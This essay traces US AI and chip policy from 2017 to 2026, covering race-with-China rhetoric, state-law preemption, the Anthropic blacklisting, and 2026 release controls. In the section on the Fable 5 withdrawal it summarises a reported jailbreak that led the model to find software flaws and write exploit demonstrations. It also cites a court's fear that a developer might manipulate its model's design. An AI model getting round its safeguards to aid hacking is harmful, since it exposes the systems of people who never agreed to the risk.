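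The controls slowed Chinese chip makers but did not stop them. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, although Chinese factories could not buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The factories used older machines and more steps, which raised costs and produced more faulty chips. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia had sold in China the year before.

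Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 discredited the controls, whether the company had managed without the best American chips or had obtained them illegally. A House committee believed it had obtained them illegally. But DeepSeek's success does not by itself discredit the controls, because the company could have trained a good model on a limited stock of chips and still have been held back by the limit.

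### Intel and Gazelle

Supporters of the Pentagon's 1990 investment in Gazelle Microcircuits had also pointed to a foreign rival, but the official responsible lost his job over it, while the president himself announced the Intel deal.

Gazelle's failure would have left Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments in business, but by 2025 Intel was the only company that developed and manufactured the most advanced processors in the United States. If its factories closed, the country would depend on TSMC and Samsung, even if some of their plants were on American soil. The government could, however, have helped Intel by paying the grants it had already promised, so Intel's weakness explains why it received support better than it explains why the government took shares.

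The president also had more power over Intel. He wanted the investment himself, and his commerce secretary controlled billions of dollars in CHIPS Act funds that Intel needed, so the president could take the shares without asking Congress for money. The legal basis was weaker than for the Gazelle deal, which rested on an explicit power to invest. The CHIPS Act neither mentioned nor forbade shareholdings, and Intel warned investors that a court might find the deal unauthorised.

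The Republican Party had become more willing to accept government support for chosen companies since George H. W. Bush's advisers objected to it. In 2025 Senator Rand Paul called the government's stake in Intel a step towards socialism, and Larry Kudlow, who had dismissed the idea of buying Nokia or Ericsson five years earlier, was uncomfortable with it. Few other prominent Republicans objected. Sanders supported the deal, which gave the public the shares he had wanted in 2022.

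## Frontier AI, 2017 to 2025: the race as an argument against regulation

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030. American defence contractors and technology companies noticed quickly. According to Transformer, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the coming contest with the space race. Over the next eight years Americans cited Chinese AI to argue for public money, limits on trade with China and, increasingly, freedom from regulation at home.

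### Early uses of the argument

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of the research laboratory OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch. OpenAI eventually raised billions of dollars from Microsoft.

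In April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. He told them that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors" working under different rules. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms, in case anyone proposed it. The Defense Department had defended AT&T in a similar way in the 1950s, but AT&T was doing military work at the time. Congress had not passed a general privacy law before the hearing and did not pass one afterward, so Zuckerberg's warning probably changed little.

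The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, wanted the state to do more. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and several other members came from the industry. In its 2021 report the commission asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Some people from the commission later helped carry out its advice. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the chip controls of October 2022 partly to Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission before joining the White House.

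### Biden's reporting duties

President Biden's advisers came to believe that whichever country reached AGI first might gain a lasting advantage. They restricted China's access to chips and used the same belief to justify some oversight of American companies, since a government that expects AI to determine the balance of power has good reason to know what its own companies are building.

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information from industry. The order covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than outside researchers believed any company had yet used. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model), and what their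 safety tests had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes the order for mentioning civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination while keeping its most forceful provisions for other matters. Even those provisions were mild, since no company needed permission to train or release a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finished it. Republican critics still objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to get goods made, not to supervise software.

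### California's safety bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test very powerful AI models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

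Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller ones in risky uses. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but he did not give China as his reason. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Andreessen Horowitz got the veto it wanted, though Newsom may have worried more about losing companies to other states than about China.

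### The submissions of March 2025

Early in 2025 the new Trump administration asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times. The company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal it made, including faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. It also asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation on security, arguing that a "patchwork" of state rules would undermine America's lead.

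OpenAI also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted work, arguing that Chinese developers would use the material anyway. American publishers and authors would have borne the cost. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives this request as an example of companies using the race to oppose particular rules.

Google likewise asked for federal preemption of state laws on the most capable models. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, wanted the government to remove barriers to energy supply and to government use of AI, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models quickly for security risks.

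Altman's position changed more than his rhetoric did. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

### Trump's repeal and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. A week later David Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 could not have caused the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised six months earlier. The order also mostly required reports, so it is hard to see how it had hamstrung American companies.

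The administration published its Action Plan that July under the title "Winning the Race" and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. It proposed removing federal rules that hindered AI, speeding up permits for data centres, buying more AI for the government, especially the armed forces, and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It kept some oversight by also proposing that federal experts test frontier models for national security risks. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) lists the plan among executive actions that also include the Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched that November to apply AI to science.

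The two administrations shared a rival but disagreed about what winning meant.

| | Biden, to January 2025 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Reaching AGI before China | Having the world use American chips, software and models |
| Main obstacle | China's access to American chips | Regulation at home and slow permits for data centres |
| Duties on developers | Reports on the largest models and their safety tests | Those duties repealed |
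| State AI laws | Left alone | Lawsuits and conditions on federal money |

The table simplifies both administrations' positions. Trump's officials disagreed about AGI, for example, and one of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". Still, the differences in the table explain much of the change in policy. If the aim is to reach a particular technology first, selling chips to a rival is self-defeating and monitoring domestic laboratories is prudent, whereas if the aim is market share, chip sales help and domestic rules look like a hindrance.

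### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, said at the time the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and Sacks supported it.

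Cruz's committee tied the ban to $500 million of new money for broadband, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, but she soon withdrew from the compromise. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against removing it, according to Inside Privacy.

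The senators who struck the ban did not reject the race framing. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, had told a hearing in May that "we want to win against China". She defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and called for a federal framework that would speed up American leadership. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force, according to Reason, and the ban would have removed protections that people already had.

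Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the administration used other means. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told officials to identify state laws that would make models alter truthful answers, and restricted states' access to broadband money unless they complied with a proposed national framework. The Senate had removed a similar link between broadband money and state AI laws five months earlier.

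In 2018 the FCC limited what cities could charge for 5G equipment by interpreting a statute that already forbade some local rules. Congress had passed no such statute for AI and had just declined to write one.

### Studies of the rhetoric

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into recurring ideas. Industry witnesses often expressed three ideas that senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism". Chris Coons of Delaware, a member of the Democratic majority, said he worried that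 Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

Leach noticed that senators often dropped the qualifications that witnesses had attached to their claims. Altman had said that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, while the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed such things among AI's productive uses. Leach reports examples rather than frequencies, so it is harder to tell how common each idea was. The study also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. The hearings produced no law, and they cannot show whether the framing stopped one.

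Schmid and her co-authors examined their 34 government strategy papers for whether one side's gain had to be another's loss, which organisations took part, what the motives were, and what governments took AI to be. They found that the United States stressed removing barriers to innovation as early as 2018, while the European Union stressed regulation and legal liability. Both described themselves as competing, so the wish to deregulate came from an existing American view of how innovation works, and the race gave it a more urgent justification. They also found that governments had opportunities to cooperate across borders but that these "are rarely used", in the words of PEASEC, their research group in Darmstadt. Strategy papers are public statements and may leave out governments' private motives.

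Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who warned in 2018 of the dangers of race rhetoric, has since studied who promotes it. He and three colleagues, one of whom wrote Transformer's article, compared what companies, investors and officials said about China with what they wanted from government. They found two networks. One, around Schmidt, Anthropic and several think tanks, favoured the Biden-era chip controls. The other, around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, had close ties to Trump's appointees and favoured deregulation. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for think tanks in the first network. The research shows convincingly who stood to gain from the race story. It cannot show how many of them believed it, and it does not establish that any particular policy would have failed without it.

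### Would deregulation win the race?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri asks whether removing rules would help to win an AI race, leaving aside whether one exists. He argues that it would help only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot soon erase, rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first adds more to national security than hasty, lightly supervised release takes away.

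Abiri's evidence against a durable lead comes mainly from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that the cost of matching an older model falls quickly, many developers publish their models, and researchers change jobs.

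These figures exaggerate the convergence somewhat. By the end of 2024 the best models were close to the highest achievable score on MMLU, so the test was little use for comparing them. Abiri also cites a $6 million training cost for a DeepSeek model but concedes that developing it probably cost far more. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones.

People who favour racing reply that a short lead can grow. Abiri reports their reasons fairly: only a few companies can afford the largest data centres, chip controls hold China back, and customers who build their work around one company's AI find it expensive to switch. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has argued that advantages in AI compound, so the first leader becomes very hard to catch. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead will also mean a much larger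 difference in ability than it did in 2024. Abiri's data, which end in early 2025, cannot rule this out.

Abiri's case that rules do not slow companies much relies largely on other industries. In Britain, the financial regulator let new firms test products under supervision, and they won approval 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator fixed deadlines and more money. These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, not that it is as fast as no regulation. Abiri admits that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

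China is the most relevant case, and both sides can cite it. Since August 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, so Sacks was wrong to suggest that China would not regulate. American speakers were also inconsistent on this point. In a 2024 hearing that Leach analysed, the head of an American AI company warned senators against copying China's approach because the state controlled so much. But Abiri reports that the Chinese rules delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months, which is a serious setback if leads last only months.

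American regulators, however, were not proposing anything like it. Biden's reporting duties would have delayed companies very little, so Abiri's second objection is stronger against the 2025 repeal than as a general rule. It would be weaker if companies had to wait for a license.

On security, Abiri argues that deregulation makes it easier for criminals and hostile states to use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, then for biological weapons, and in the long run makes companies more likely to deploy systems nobody can control. US rules can't stop a rival from building dangerous models, but some rules work regardless of who built the model. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, it becomes harder to produce a biological weapon with either Chinese or American AI.

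The best-known argument for racing starts from the premise that AI could be dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned the Senate of grave threats within two or three years but said that pausing would only "hand over" power to adversaries with different values. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on making AI safe, while a narrow lead would not. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, but that does not make his argument wrong.

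Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that an American government with such a lead would care enough about safety to use it. They see little sign of such concern in the current administration. The plan also does not support deregulation. Competing companies have little reason to give up a lead voluntarily, so somebody would have to make them, and the government would need to know how far ahead they were, which it would have learned from Biden's reports. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, also thinks the race between the superpowers is real, and is alarmed that neither it nor the race between companies is "in any meaningful sense regulated".

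### Is China racing for general AI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue in The Wire China that China is not trying to reach AGI first. They say that most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that the government mainly wants companies to use AI to raise productivity. They write that the race to AGI is "being run between U.S. companies".

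The public record mostly supports those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state effort to build AGI would probably require. Chinese AI companies also have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

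Other evidence suggests that China does seek leadership in advanced AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and pressed for self-reliance in chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China plan to invest a trillion yuan and a report that Beijing had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. After earlier official silence on general AI, the five-year plan of March 2026 included a cautious promise to "explore development paths" for it.

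None of this settles what China's leaders intend. Abiri points out that they deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their aims from speeches and published rules. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not "obviously" racing, "at any rate in public". The absence of a state project is also weaker evidence that China is not racing than it seems, because the United States had no state project to build AGI in 2025 either. American companies were racing with private money, and some Chinese companies were trying to do the same with less money.

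Whether China is trying to reach AGI first matters more for Biden's policy than for Trump's. If it is not, the main reason for Biden's hurry largely disappears, although China's armed forces could still use American chips. Trump's officials mostly wanted the world to run on American technology, and China clearly competes with the United States there, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release some of the best freely available models. Losing part of the market in this commercial rivalry would not threaten national survival, which is the danger companies invoked when they asked for relief from state laws.

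American rhetoric may also change what China does. Samm Sacks, a China researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line, which announced a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

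## Frontier AI in 2026: compulsion, release controls and public stakes

By the end of 2025 the Trump administration had repealed Biden's reporting duties for AI developers and was trying to override state AI laws. Between February and July 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms, made the company withdraw its two strongest models, and held back the public release of OpenAI's next model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, though Congress had passed no law creating one.

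### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Defense Department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to be able to use AI for any lawful purpose. In a January 2026 strategy memo, he had described military AI as a race that speed would decide and judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

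In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened it with one of two penalties. The department could use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude on the government's terms, or it could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

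The Pentagon probably could not have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without usage limits. It could have placed a priority-rated order and argued that Claude without the limits was the same product under a different contract. Anthropic could have answered that removing the limits would mean retraining the model, and the rules on rated orders let a supplier refuse to supply a product it does not make. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose the designation instead. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within a day.

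Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the blacklisting as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin found that the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but could not bar contractors from unrelated dealings with the company as punishment for its refusal and its public criticism of the government.

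On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the parallel designation, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but Lin's order prevents the wider boycott. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

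Hegseth's belief in a race explains why he wanted the limits removed, but not the blacklisting, which deprived the armed forces of one of the best American models. The appeals court upheld the designation because the supplier might prove unreliable, a concern that would have been the same without China.

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which let them use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses.

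Mythos complicated the administration's use of race framing. In 2025 officials had argued that American rules would help China by slowing American companies. But releasing a model that could break into computer systems too early might also help China, by giving Chinese hackers access to it, and could do as much damage as a delay. Rivalry with China was now a reason both to speed up releases and to restrict them.

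Some conservatives still saw no need for new powers. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. It warned that a federal choke point on releases would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

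A draft executive order that month provided for a government review of up to 90 days. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that the White House withdrew the draft over concern that it would weaken the United States against China. The version Trump signed on June 2 kept the review but, because of this concern, limited it to 30 days.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) begins by attributing America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether their models qualify. They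 may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. This period comes before the first limited release, so the public may wait longer.

The order described all of this as voluntary and not intended to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

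### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had strong ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered such a model too dangerous for the public.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico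 report that officials first asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, wrote that the report raised concern in the White House about China's access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration.

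Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, a Chinese company was already offering everything the order kept from China. The government might still have feared that someone would later find a broader jailbreak, which Anthropic thought likely. The Commerce letter did not give this reason or describe the danger.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review post, shows that the legal basis was also weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to citizens of every foreign country. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question to Fable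 sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has long regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to the technology itself. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the replies, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The post's counter-argument is that the department's rules do not count potential access alone as a release. They also let companies share a program's compiled form with foreigners in the United States, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The administration had weakened its own position in May 2025, when it dropped Biden's last major chip rule, which would have put model weights on the export control list. A legal technology company sued over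 the June 12 order on June 23.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts but refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government computing power for official tests and earlier access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision resulted from a review of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The same report described the move as supporting American leadership in AI. Rivalry with China had thus been a reason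 both to withdraw the models and, less than three weeks later, to restore them.

### GPT-5.6

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been discussing its next model with officials since before June 12. Altman spoke to Lutnick about GPT-5.6 on June 24. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to release it to everyone. The company wrote that a process like this should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests, and on July 7 the administration agreed to a broad launch. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported that the launch was expected that Thursday.

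OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and, unlike in Anthropic's case, no legal order compelled it. But it chose to cooperate two weeks after the Commerce Department took a competitor's best models off the market in one evening.

### Licensing without a statute

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, argues against these practices in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. He objects to the secrecy and to one person's control. A president could give one party's national committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other, or approve a model from a company the president's family had invested in and block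 its rival.

Some supporters of AI regulation also criticized the administration's methods. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June 12 order the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release, without agreed thresholds or formal tests. It added that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an act of revenge. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress had written into law.

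The voluntary framework did not supply that process. The White House finished the framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the June order classified only the tests and the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies had attended the briefing on the framework, and that smaller laboratories and those that publish their models feared rules written around the largest firms. In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch.

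The Trump administration had scrapped Biden's reporting requirements as a burden on innovation, but its own controls went much further. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's early hands-off approach and that some in it now missed Biden's rules, which had at least been written down.

AI capabilities explain part of this reversal, because they gave officials a specific fear about hacking that they had not had in January 2025. The tools available to officials explain much of the rest. A licensing law would have needed a majority in a Congress whose Republican leaders had spent 2025 trying to remove AI rules, whereas an export control letter takes effect when it arrives. Congress had enacted both the atomic energy monopoly of 1946 and the satellite controls of 1999, so the companies they affected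 at least knew what the law required.

Some analysts used the race with China as an argument against the controls. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting releases and exports would slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign sales. The June shutdown partly supports this warning. A foreign business that lost Fable overnight had good reason to consider a Chinese model that it could download and that nobody could switch off. Eighteen days without one product probably didn't make many customers switch, but repeated interruptions would.

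### Beijing's control of its own companies

China's government licenses AI openly. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion, covering political content as well as safety. Companies must also register their algorithms, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated material. How officials apply these rules is often opaque, but the rules are public, unlike those of the American framework.

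The Chinese rules exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so DeepSeek and Alibaba can publish models for anyone in the world to download. Beijing restricts what its own citizens may use but lets the technology leave the country, because it cares most about information at home and gains influence when foreigners build on Chinese models. The Commerce Department's order of June 12 had the opposite purpose of restricting foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

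Beijing also has influence inside some companies through state-backed investors, which hold 1 per cent stakes in important subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The ByteDance shares came with the right to appoint a director, which the American government did not get with its much larger stake in Intel.

Chinese officials have more power than American ones over where people and companies go. They have reportedly warned AI researchers about travel, and in April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. The government has used these powers mainly to keep talent and technology in Chinese hands. These actions do not show that Beijing is directing a race to AGI, since a government could want to control its companies and prevent foreign takeovers for other reasons.

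### Proposals for public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies would pay a tax in shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders asked who would control AI and who would benefit from it. He also mentioned the fear that systems smarter than people might one day act independently, with catastrophic results. His argument did not depend on a rival country. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agreed that the concentration of wealth and power was the most urgent danger of AI, but favoured a different remedy.

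Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes in AI companies. His administration had already acquired stakes in many other businesses. The Cato Institute counted 20 private companies in which the government held shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later) or golden shares, a contested figure that Fortune (2026) cites. Officials had justified the Intel stake partly on the grounds of American dominance in AI, but the talk of AI stakes in June was mostly about whether the public should share in the profits. Altman rejected the 50 per cent stake that Sanders wanted but supported what he called the general idea, according to Workers' Voice (2026), a socialist newspaper citing the Associated Press. OpenAI reportedly offered a stake of 5 per cent.

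David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, also opposed the plan, calling it "a dangerous, half-baked proposal that no liberal should support". Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, thought the supporters of nationalisation had the momentum and told other executives that they were too relaxed about it.

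The plan would make money only if the companies made profits, and most of them did not. Fortune (2026) noted that they were burning tens of billions of dollars a year, with Anthropic a partial exception, and described a government stake in them as "a bailout in a blazer". A tax paid in shares would cost the Treasury nothing upfront, while buying shares, as Washington did with Intel, puts public money at risk.

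Owning half the shares would let a government insist on safety even at a loss to itself, but the fund would also give officials a financial reason to approve a release they would otherwise have questioned. Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $47 billion a year in May. Had the government owned half the company in June, withdrawing Fable 5 would have cut the value of its own investment. The government already faced a similar conflict with its 25 per cent charge on Nvidia's sales to China.

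By August some advocates had moved from proposing part-ownership to proposing full ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued that the government could align the models with democratic values rather than corporate profits. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator.) They cited space and telecommunications as American precedents. The space programme is the better precedent, since private shareholders owned both COMSAT and AT&T. The markets had not rejected Anthropic by the end of the year. Its shares, sold to the public at $83, traded at about $98 on November 30.

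### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. That month, during a state visit by Xi, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

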